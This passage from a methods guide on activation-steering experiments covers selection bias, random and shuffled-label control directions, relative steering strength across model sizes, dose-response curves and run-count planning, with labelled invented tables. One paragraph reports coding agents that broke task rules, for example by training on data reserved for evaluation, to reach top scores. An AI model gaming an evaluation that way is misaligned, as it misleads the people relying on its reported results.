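At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 kept their behavioural gain, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. These failures don't necessarily mean that steering did damage, and Raj warns that this limit is sensitive to sampling error. Suppose an intervention changes 5 percent of answers but is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, so that it does no net harm. With the final test's 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, it would meet the 1-point limit on all three only about 6 percent of the time. If it changed 2 percent of answers, it would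 pass about 40 percent of the time. A strict limit needs far more questions than a loose one, and an experimenter with only a few hundred can't usefully set a 1-point limit.

A capability limit also protects only what it measures. With the interventions frozen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that played no part in the selection, fell by 10.2 points on average. (Raj used only 64 of its problems, so just 14 of the 56 individual falls were clearly distinguishable from zero.)

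In a small experiment, choosing the operating point on the 50 tasks and then doing fresh runs on the same 50 is enough if the claim covers only those tasks. The fresh runs remove the luck of the sampled tokens. They don't support a claim about tasks of that kind in general, because the chosen operating point may happen to suit these 50.

Experimenters select models as well as layers and strengths. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, piloted an intervention on two models with 30 stories per condition, found that it worked on OLMo but not on Gemma, and ran the main experiment on OLMo alone. They point out that the main experiment isn't an independent replication, because its 100 seeds include all 30 from the pilot. Fresh seeds would have taken no extra compute. The rejected model also belongs in the write-up, since readers would otherwise think the method had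 worked on every model tried.

### What control directions rule out

A gain on unused data shows that the chosen intervention works, but it may work for a reason unrelated to the vector's intended meaning. Any sufficiently large disturbance can make a model less cautious, more talkative or more likely to say yes, and some tasks reward that. Control directions measure this effect. Raj used three kinds, with 20 directions of each kind at every operating point:

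- Random directions of the same length as the steering vector.
- Shuffled-label directions. A coin toss for each example pair decides whether to swap its wanted and unwanted members, and the average difference is then rescaled to the original length. This keeps the examples and the method but removes the consistent labelling.
- Random directions with matched side effects. Raj adjusts their strength until they change the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector does. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.

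The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 on the test sets. The average gain for each kind of control in each model was between −0.011 and +0.014.

Controls can average near zero even when some of them push the score strongly up or down. Raj therefore also checked how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. It did so at 96 percent of the operating points against random directions, 84 percent against controls with matched side effects, and 72 percent against shuffled-label controls.

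*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) helps explain why shuffled labels are the hardest control to beat. Suppose the differences between the paired examples all lie roughly along one line in activation space. Adding them with random signs gives a short vector along that line, and rescaling it to full length gives something close to the real vector or its opposite. In a test of an anti-sycophancy vector on Qwen3-14B, a quarter of 320 shuffled-label directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had similarities above 0.8. A steering vector that fails to beat its shuffled versions may therefore still be good. Because near-copies and near-opposites cancel in an average, Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities alongside the comparison.

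They also argue against matching on length alone. A model's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disrupt its text by very different amounts. Relative strength, covered in the next section, corrects for the scale of the activations but not for this difference in sensitivity. When Luo and colleagues matched 320 random directions to the real vector on side effects, the random ones produced 26.5 percent of its effect on average, although none equalled it. Their detailed measurements cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the percentage may well differ elsewhere. But they show that when a vector is compared only with the unsteered baseline, part of its apparent effect can be one that a random disturbance would also produce.

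In a similar case, Jung and colleagues steered OLMo towards or away from events that change the relationships between characters, and measured the share of such events in 100 stories per condition. At one strength, steering towards them raised the share by 17.1 points and steering away lowered it by 24.4. A random direction of the same size lowered it by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from −11.2 to −1.9. At twice that strength, steering towards the events raised the share by 26.1 points and steering away lowered it by 32.7, while the random direction lowered it by 7.8. Both real effects are clearly larger than the random one, but roughly a quarter of the fall from steering away might come from disturbance alone. They used only one random direction, and they acknowledge that it can't show what random directions do in general.

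In a study of chest X-rays, the controls removed most of the apparent benefit of steering. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer yes or no when asked whether an image shows pneumonia. They tried 45 combinations of layer and strength on 100 images, set decision thresholds on another 100, and tested on 624. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. At a fixed threshold, a pneumonia vector raised the F1 of one model, MedGemma, from 0.576 to 0.868, but a vector built from generic yes and no statements raised it to 0.873.

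Farina and colleagues applied 20 random vectors at each chosen layer and strength. For the model CheXOne, all three steering vectors performed within or near the range of the random ones, as did two of MedGemma's three. Tuning the threshold separately for each arm explained most of the remaining gain. The unsteered MedGemma then reached 0.891, and the one steered with the pneumonia vector reached 0.885. Only the third model, NV-Reason, kept a clear improvement, from 0.769 to 0.862 or 0.873 depending on the vector. An experimenter who tunes the steered arm should tune the baseline equally. For a steering paper about reasoning, that could mean trying several prompts for the unsteered model.

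MedGemma's pneumonia vector beat the random ones but improved nothing once both arms had a tuned threshold. Comparing a vector with random directions shows whether it does more than an arbitrary disturbance, but not which of several meanings it carries. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests vectors meant to push a model towards one of three social judgments, labelled A, B and C. When the letters were reassigned to different judgments, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letter. In one rearrangement, the push towards the letter was 3.00 on a log-probability scale and the push towards the intended judgment was −0.33. These figures have the average effect of five random directions subtracted, so the random controls had not exposed the problem. A steering experiment with lettered answers should reassign the letters as well as use random controls.

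### How many control directions

An empirical p-value for a steering vector comes from its rank among the controls. Luo and colleagues use the standard formula:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that do at least as well}}{\text{number of controls}+1}$$

With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, however widely the steering vector beats them all. That barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and it fails once the analyst corrects for testing more than one vector. To test all six models in the invented example with the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by six, each model needs at least 119 control directions. Luo and colleagues first screened with 100 directions of each of three kinds. The smallest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01, so they moved to 320 directions of each kind. Raj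 had only 20 per kind and treats the comparison with their 97.5th percentile as descriptive.

The same limit applies to any test based on random resampling. In one secondary analysis, Jung and colleagues made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but the first comparison had to reach 0.00004, so no result could have been significant.

A few controls still help estimate how much of the gain comes from disturbance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* subtracts the average effect of five random directions, which gives a corrected gain but not a precise p-value. For this purpose, three directions with one run each are better than one direction with three runs. Suppose the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and single runs have the usual 4. Three runs with one direction then estimate the average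 effect of random directions with a standard error of $\sqrt{25+16/3}$, or 5.5 points. One run with each of three directions gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(25+16)/3}$, or 3.7 points.

### When tasks and runs are scarce

Splitting 50 tasks into 25 for selection and 25 for the test makes the test less precise, which is a concern in a small experiment. If true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, and the final test keeps the same number of graded answers, the standard error of one model's gain rises from 4.8 to 6.0 points. For one model with no true gain, the typical error is about the same with or without splitting, because using all 50 tasks for both selection and the test gives less noise but adds a bias of about 4 points. Splitting is easier to justify for an average over six models, because adding models reduces part of the noise but not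 the bias, and a confidence interval doesn't include the bias.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, studied this trade-off in simulated experiments, mostly with two treatments. Splitting the data removed the selection bias, but it widened the intervals and led to the worse treatment more often, because the choice used only half the data. When one treatment was better by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate was the best option, but a steering experimenter with a 3-point gain usually can't tell whether the difference is that clear. Hu and Tang also tested a rule that chose a rewrite on half the items and accepted it only if the other half confirmed the gain. Over four combinations of model and task, it ended an average of 1.6 points below the simple keep-if-better rule, with a standard error of 1.2. In one of the four, it lost 6.4 points, with a standard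 error of 1.9, so choosing on half the data can give a much worse result.

Cross-fitting wastes less data. The experimenter chooses a setting on the first 25 tasks and tests it on the other 25, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. All 50 tasks contribute to the test, and none is used to test a setting it helped choose. Berman and colleagues found that this gave the least bias when the treatments were nearly equal, although its confidence intervals were too narrow in small samples. The two halves may also lead to different settings, in which case the average estimates how well the selection method works, which isn't quite the same as the gain from either setting.

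Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their method, SIREN, on that distinction in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of tasks into a scoring part and a held-out part. In each split, they use the scoring part to weight the candidates rather than pick one winner, and they then average the held-out results across splits. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10 percent more weight, so the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. An experimenter who plans to use only the best setting would need a weighting that favors the top scorer much more strongly.

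An experimenter can often avoid splitting the scarce data. The search can use other questions of the same kind, or a score that takes less compute, such as the answer probabilities that Raj used, which need no generated text. The layer and strength can also come from earlier work on the same model. A setting fixed this way may not be the best one, but its measured gain has no selection bias. If the search has already used the test tasks, a small check on unused items is much better than none. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, using a tenth of the resources the search took, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

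Control runs come out of the same budget as the main comparison. In the six-model example, testing three random directions per model with one run each would add 18 runs to the 36, and testing twenty per model would add 120. The section on dividing the runs covers how many the main comparison needs. How much priority the controls deserve depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to know whether the steered model scores higher can put nearly all the runs into a clean test on unused tasks. Researchers who claim that their vector represents honesty or careful reasoning need the controls as much as the baseline. With a small budget, a sensible compromise is to run a large set of control directions on the smallest model, where runs take the least compute, and three on each of the others. The claim that the vector beats random directions is then well tested only for the smallest model.

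## Making the intervention comparable across sizes and architectures

Reusing a layer and strength that worked well for one model gives the other models different interventions. If an experimenter added $2v$ at layer 14 in all six models of the example, the relative size of the change would vary, because the models' activations differ in size and their steering vectors differ in length. Layer 14 is also near the middle of a 32-layer model but in the first fifth of an 80-layer one. Any trend in the gains could come from these differences rather than from how steerable large and small models are.

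### Why one coefficient gives different pushes

The size of an activation vector is its norm, $\|h\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the norm usually grows with depth, but the rate varies widely between models. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), the norm grows roughly 90- to 190-fold over the depth of Qwen and Llama models, but only 5-fold in Gemma2-2B and 7-fold in Pythia-12B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares Llama, GPT-J and Pythia at five layers. Llama has the smallest norm at all five, and the norms of the other two are 4.8 to 20.1 times as large.

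Width contributes too. If the entries keep the same typical size, doubling their number raises the norm by a factor of 1.4. The design of the layers can matter far more: *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) changes how layers insert their updates into the stream, which shrinks the norm about 120-fold in one model. Within a family, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest single activation usually rises with parameter count, although Gemma2's 9-billion model peaks below its 2-billion one. (The largest activation is only a rough guide to the typical norm.)

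These differences matter because most current models normalise the stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before passing it to a layer. The layer therefore responds mainly to the stream's direction, and adding a vector of norm 8 can turn an activation of norm 40 much further than an activation of norm 400.

Steering vectors also vary in length, but this doesn't always explain why models need different coefficients. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute the gap mainly to the lengths of their directions, which are 0.87 to 2.14 in Llama and exactly 1 in Gemma. But their formula divides each direction by its length before applying the coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 adds a vector of length 10 in either model. The gap is more likely due to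 larger activations in Gemma.

### Relative strength and fractional depth

Relative strength expresses the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation at the layer where it goes in:

$$\eta=\frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{\operatorname{mean}\|h\|}$$

The mean is over the unsteered model's activations. Raj reports this quantity alongside the raw coefficient and converts layer numbers to fractional depth, $\delta=\ell/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\ell$ counts them from zero. The first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1.

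Suppose the 8- and 70-billion models in the six-model example have the following measurements, which are also invented.

| | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 80 |
| Layer nearest fractional depth 0.45 | 14 | 36 |
| Length of the steering vector there | 4 | 6 |
| Mean activation norm there | 40 | 120 |
| Relative strength with a coefficient of 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Coefficient needed for a relative strength of 0.20 | 2 | 4 |

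*Invented data.*

With a coefficient of 2 in both models, the larger model is steered at half the relative strength of the smaller one, even though its steering vector is longer. If the experimenter first rescales both vectors to length one, a relative strength of 0.20 requires a coefficient of 8 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger.

A paper has to state which token positions it includes in the mean norm, because the first position often has an enormous activation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a peak of 310 times the normal size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. In a 100-token prompt, including that position would multiply the mean by about 4.1 in Llama and 1.1 in Gemma, so the same real push would appear about four times weaker in Llama. Leaving out the first position avoids this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation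 Steering* instead scales each push to the norm of the token that receives it.

Conventions for depth differ less. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, divide the layer number by the total number of layers, which puts layer 20 at 77 percent depth in Gemma-2-2B and 48 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Raj's formula gives 80 and 49 percent.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using the activation norm as the unit. In its model, activations have norms of about 244 to 391 and steering directions have lengths of 33 to 59, so a vector as long as the activation norm would be about seven times longer than any contrast in the data. This is a good reason to avoid a relative strength of 1, but not to stop measuring strength relative to the norm. Adding one unscaled steering vector in that model gives a relative strength of about 0.14, which is a sensible place to start a search.

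### The 17-model audit

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much these choices matter on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their steering vector for a concept such as Paris was the average activation on sentences about the concept minus the average on neutral sentences. They measured how much the vector raised the log-probability, after neutral prompts, of words for the concept ("Eiffel", "French") relative to words for a matched concept, such as Tokyo.

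They first used an uncorrected procedure, which applied the raw vector with the same coefficient and at the same fractional depth in every model and scored the effect by the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose steadily with size, which made steerability appear to emerge with scale. But the length of the raw vector varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to size, so the same coefficient produced a stronger intervention in some models than in others.

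The corrected procedure set the strength as a fraction of the activation norm and chose each model's layer and strength on some of the 24 concepts before testing on the rest. Steering still worked at every size, and the slope was +0.31 in log-probability per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Making the strength comparable was not enough by itself. With a relative strength of 1 at two-thirds of the depth in every model, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. When each model's layer and strength were instead chosen on separate concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75.

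To find which choice had produced the original trend, Wu and colleagues used the same log-probability score and 24 concepts throughout, and varied whether the strength was raw or relative and whether the setting was fixed or held-out. None of the four combinations had a significant trend. Even raw strength with a fixed setting gave a slope of +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. They conclude that correcting any one of three choices (raw strength, a fixed setting or the first-token score) removes the apparent rise.

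A probability score can create a trend because it favours models that already give the target word a fairly high probability. Raising a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 percent adds 0.09 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 30 percent adds 20. On a log scale, the first change is larger (2.3 versus 1.1). But the results from the four combinations don't justify saying that the trend was removed. The slope with both corrections was +0.31, no smaller than the +0.22 without them, and an interval that barely includes zero is weak evidence that a trend has gone. Identifying the responsible factor would require an interval for the difference between slopes.

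The intervals also depend on what the analyst resamples. The interval from −0.11 to +0.73 comes from resampling concepts, so it describes how much the slope for these five models might vary with different concepts. Fitting a line to the five models' average effects (9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1) gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but treating the model as the unit of analysis gives an interval from −3.7 to +4.3. That interval allows anything from a fall of 17 to a rise of 19 over the 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, when the average effect is only 12. Wu and colleagues read their result as no detectable trend, not as evidence that steerability is the same at every size.

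In the four-way comparison, the slope for relative strength with held-out settings has an interval eight times as wide, from −2.87 to +4.05. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the prompts can widen an interval by at most about 40 percent, so something else must have differed too.

They quantised their models from 24 to 72 billion parameters, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. To check whether this mattered, they ran Qwen3-32B in both 8-bit and the usual 16-bit format. The effects were 4.9 and 4.3, although the text is inconsistent about which format gave which. This is reassuring for 8-bit versions of that model, but the check doesn't cover 4-bit precision, which they used for 70- to 72-billion-parameter models that didn't fit in memory at 8 bits. An experimenter who must quantise the largest model can run a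 smaller one from the same family at both precisions.

### Dose-response curves

A comparison at one steering strength can mislead even when the scale is right, because the effect of steering doesn't grow in proportion to its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shapes of several dose-response curves for a simplified model and tests them on eleven language models.

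As steering strength increases, the probability of most individual words related to the concept rises to a peak, then falls as probability concentrates on a few words. The share of outputs that express the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. General prediction error has a minimum at zero strength and, near zero, grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in error. At very large strengths, normalisation leaves little except the steering vector's direction, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

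As steering gets stronger, a task score can rise with the concept and then fall as the text deteriorates. Wu and colleagues found this inverted U in their concept score, with the peak at a different strength in each model. In their example from Llama-3.1-8B, a relative strength of 0.2 moved a story's setting to Paris and kept the prose fluent, but 0.35 made the model repeat "Parisian". Their searches started at 0.25 for models up to 14 billion parameters and at 0.5 for larger ones. The audit may therefore have scored some models at strengths where they could no longer write usable text.

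The upper limit of the coefficient search matters too. Khan and colleagues searched coefficients up to 20 for the smallest one that raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate by 10 points. At layer 20, only 2 of 75 directions failed to reach that increase, but at layer 36, 46 of 100 failed. A paper that reported only the success rate within this range could make layer 36 look unsteerable, when it might just need a larger coefficient.

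When the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid may be too narrow. For all five Qwen3 models in the audit, the best depth was 0.8, the deepest of the three searched, so their best layers could lie deeper still.

### What equal relative strength leaves unequal

Dividing by the activation norm removes most, but not all, of the difference in scale between models. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, estimated the coefficient at which steering reached half its full effect in chat, for six combinations of model and steering direction. The coefficients differed by a factor of up to 479. Dividing each by its model's activation norm reduced that factor to 21.7. Five of the six, all but Gemma-3-12B, then agreed to within a factor of 2.7.

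One reason for the remaining difference is that later layers can amplify a push or absorb it. For a small push of length $c$ along a direction $u$ of length one, Luo and colleagues give the approximate KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,u^\top F u$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures the uneven sensitivity to different directions mentioned in the previous section. $F$ differs between models and layers, and setting $c$ to a fixed fraction of the activation norm doesn't correct for that.

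The same relative strength can have different effects at different depths. Raj steered one behaviour and measured the effect on another at seven depths in four models, always at a relative strength of 0.20. The average size of the effect was about 0.036 near a fractional depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Layers at the same fractional depth aren't always equivalent across models either. The best layers for Raj's seven behaviours were at depths of 0.35 to 0.52 in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5.

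Relative strength also doesn't account for the number of steered positions. Presa and de Oliveira add their vector only at the latest token, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add theirs at every position of the prompt, which could mean hundreds of additions at the same relative strength. Each chat model also wraps prompts in its own template of markers, so the tenth token may be part of the question in one model and part of the template in another. Raj keeps each model's template and starts steering where the instruction ends and the answer begins, which matches positions across models better than a fixed token number does.

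Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can change a model's representations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from four families and found that post-training selectively rearranged the directions for moral concepts. The audit uses base versions of Qwen and Phi-4 but instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so its comparisons between families are partly comparisons between kinds of training.

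Models can also use similar directions differently. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama that records whether the model has judged a proposed answer valid. Steering along it left Llama's decisions effectively unchanged, but steering along the corresponding direction changed Gemma's, so no choice of scale would make the two interventions equivalent.

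In Raj's data, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in general prediction error, so it gives a useful first estimate of the damage. Other kinds of damage may behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on eleven measures of side effects, and the ranking of the methods changes with the measure. A ranking of models could also depend on the measure.

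### Three rules for matching models

No single scale makes everything equal, so experimenters have to choose what to hold equal. Suppose they tested three relative strengths in the same two models from the six-model example. The table shows the gains as if they were exact, although with three runs per arm each would have a standard error of about 3.3 points.

| Relative strength | Gain, 8 billion | KL, 8 billion | Gain, 70 billion | KL, 70 billion |
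|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +2 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.0125 |
| 0.20 | +5 | 0.20 | +2 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | −6 | 0.80 | +6 | 0.20 |

*Invented data. KL divergence is measured on unrelated prompts.*

Using a coefficient of 2 in both models gives the original gains of +5 and −1, while matching on relative strength at 0.20 gives +5 and +2. Matching on relative strength tests whether steering by the same proportion affects both models equally, which matters most to someone studying how networks process a disturbance. It takes almost no computation, since the norms can be measured on a few unsteered prompts.

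Matching on side effects compares how much each model gains for a given amount of disruption. At a KL divergence of 0.05, both models gain 2 points, and at 0.20 the larger one gains 6 and the smaller one 5. Luo and colleagues adjust each direction's strength until the divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11, using only neutral prompts. Other measures of disruption are possible, such as the accuracy limits in Raj's procedure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the largest effect at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85 percent. This is the right rule when damage limits how far anyone would steer. The result depends on the chosen side effect and its level, so an experimenter should fix both before seeing the gains.

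The third rule gives each model its own best held-out setting, which here yields +5 and +6. It measures how much someone could gain by tuning the intervention for their model. The audit's main comparison follows this rule. For the comparison to be fair, every model needs the same search effort and a range of strengths wide enough to include its peak. The result also depends on the quality of the search, so a model with noisier selection scores may end up with a worse setting and appear less steerable.

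The smaller model leads under the first rule, ties or trails slightly under the second, and trails under the third. So "steering helps small models most" could be true or false of the same two models, depending on the rule. With only a few dozen runs, it is usually most useful to use them on each model's held-out setting and to report its relative strength, fractional depth and KL divergence alongside the gain. Those figures take little computation and let readers see whether one model was steered much harder. They can't replace a full dose-response curve, though, because they don't show what the gain would have been at another strength.

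### From chat to agents

A steering strength calibrated for one use of a model may be wrong for another. Pinto steered models in single-turn chat and then in an agent format with instructions for using tools, sweeping the strength in both. A common summary of such a comparison is the gain in the agent setting divided by the gain in chat. A ratio below 1 could mean either that the largest attainable effect is smaller in agents or that agents need a higher steering strength.

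An invented curve shows the problem. Let the gain at relative strength $\eta$ be

$$g(\eta)=\frac{M}{1+(D/\eta)^2}$$

where $M$ is the largest attainable gain and $D$ is the strength that gives half of it. In chat, let $M=20$ points and $D=0.10$, so a strength of 0.10 gives a gain of 10. If the same strength gives only 5 points in the agent setting, the ratio is 0.5. That could mean that $M$ has fallen to 10, or that $M$ is still 20 and $D$ has risen to 0.173. At a strength of 0.40, the ratio would remain 0.5 in the first case but rise to 0.89 in the second. Pushing harder would recover most of the lost effect only in the second case.

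In all five cases where Pinto could calculate the ratio across strengths, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The required strength also shifted differently in different models. The half-effect coefficient rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent setting for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell to 62 percent of its chat value for Gemma-3-12B. The rise in Llama is less certain, because its interval includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. Even so, no single correction factor would suit both models.

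Pinto therefore advises sweeping the curve in both settings, and fits a curve only if it has at least five strengths that span a factor of four and include the half-effect point. Five strengths with three runs each in two settings would take 30 runs for a single model, not counting baselines. An experimenter with 36 runs for six models doesn't have enough runs for that, so it is better to choose the strength in the setting where the counted runs will take place.

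## Deciding how many runs to make and how to divide them

The number of runs a steering experiment needs depends mainly on the run-to-run standard deviation and the smallest gain worth detecting. It grows with the square of the standard deviation divided by that gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. In the six-model example, where the standard deviation is 4 points, detecting a 3-point gain in one model takes about 56 runs, but the example has 36 runs across all six models.

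### The planning formula

Suppose each arm has $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each arm's mean then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the gain has one of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs a measured gain at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measured gain to clear that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true gain $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

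$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

| True gain (points) | Runs per arm | Runs for one model | Runs to test six models separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 28 | 56 | 336 |
| 2 | 63 | 126 | 756 |

*Runs needed for 80 percent power with a standard deviation of 4 points.*

The formula can also be solved for the gain that a planned experiment can detect. An experiment with three runs per arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 9 points, but the largest gain in the six-model example is 6. The 9-point figure is optimistic because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. If the analyst estimates $\sigma$ from the same six scores and uses the t distribution, the detectable gain rises to about 12 points. Pooling the standard deviation over all 12 groups of runs lowers it to 9.5. In larger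 experiments, correcting for an estimated $\sigma$ adds only about one run per arm.

When the arms have different standard deviations, the formula becomes $n\approx7.85(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/\delta^2$. This follows from the expression for the minimum detectable effect in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026). If drawing new example pairs for every steered run raises the steered arm's standard deviation to 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes 36 runs per arm instead of 28.

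A small pilot gives an unreliable estimate of $\sigma$. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a reinforcement learning example that needs 17 runs per arm. If a five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40 percent, which is not unusual, the experimenter would plan only 7 runs per arm. They advise at least 20 pilot runs and a final number above what the formula gives. Few steering experimenters can do that many runs, but the task-by-task method described earlier estimates sampling noise well from three runs, and Wang's approximation needs only a rough idea of the score.

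Huang also tried to get more precision from the same runs by adjusting each trained model's final accuracy for its validation loss early in training. With 10 runs per model, the adjustment widened the confidence interval in all nine comparisons. With 50 runs, it narrowed eight of the nine by 2 to 9 percent. Estimating the adjustment adds noise, so this kind of correction is unlikely to help in an experiment with three runs per arm.

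### Measurements on coding agents

The largest sets of repeated runs come from coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They used two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't lower the standard deviation for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. For the median standard deviation, the formula gives 9 runs per arm to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

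The same power analysis lists two runs per arm as enough to detect a 5-point gain at the median standard deviation, but this holds only if $\sigma$ is known from elsewhere. An analyst who has to estimate $\sigma$ from those four scores has about a 44 percent chance of detecting the gain, not 80 percent.

On 50 problems of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, or 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 88 runs per arm instead of 9. Both designs use about 4,400 graded answers per arm, so using fewer problems doesn't save computation.

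In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task, in which a coding agent improves a program that predicts flight delays. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran three agents on two models, 52 times for each pairing. Among the runs that obeyed the task's rules, the median pairing had an AUC standard deviation of 0.0107, while the six pairings' average AUCs were within 0.0095 of each other.

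They then compared every possible set of three runs from one pairing with every set from another on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall average scored higher in 28 to 44 percent of the comparisons, depending on the two pairings. A normal distribution gives almost the same percentages, so the same calculation should work for steering. With a standard deviation of 4 points and three runs per arm, steering that truly adds 3 points would appear harmful about 18 percent of the time, and steering that adds 1 point about 38 percent.

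Another 156 runs tested the three agents on a larger model from the same family. The upgrade raised the average AUC by 0.0091, which is 0.87 run-to-run standard deviations but 7.1 standard errors. With about 150 runs per model, the average difference is beyond reasonable doubt, yet someone who ran each model once would still see the smaller one score higher 28 percent of the time. Detecting the upgrade takes about 21 runs per arm. Telling two agents apart on one model takes between 39 and 113, and that range is probably too low because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated it for the widest gap they observed on each model.

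Ten of the first 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Keeping them would have raised the median standard deviation to 0.0133 and increased the number of runs needed by about half. A steering experiment can have similar outliers, such as a run in which the server failed partway through. The experimenter should write the rule for excluding them before seeing which arm they favour.

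### One model or six

Thirty-six runs could be split into 18 per arm on one model, or 3 per arm on each of six models. Run-to-run noise adds the same uncertainty to the single model's gain as to the average gain across the six. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the standard error of the single model's gain is $4\sqrt{2/18}=1.33$ points. With six models, each gain has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/3}=3.27$ points, and their average has a standard error of $3.27/\sqrt6=1.33$ points.

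What the two designs can support is very different. The one-model experiment can detect a gain of about 3.7 points in that model, while the six-model experiment can't say much about any model individually. For a claim about models in general, the true gains also vary from model to model. If their standard deviation is $\tau$, an experiment with $M$ models and $n$ runs per arm has a standard error of

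$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{Mn}}$$

With 36 runs in total, $Mn$ is always 18, so the run-noise term is fixed. Only using more models reduces the other term.

| Models | Runs per arm | Standard error for this set of models | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.33 | 3.28 (the data cannot show it) |
| 3 | 6 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| 18 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.51 |

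*Invented data, in points, with $\sigma=4$ and $\tau=3$.*

The 3.28 in the first row is available only because $\tau$ is an invented number. A real experimenter with one model has no information about how gains differ between models, so no analysis of the 36 runs could produce that standard error. (The section on testing across several models covers how to estimate $\tau$ and how unreliable six models make the estimate.)

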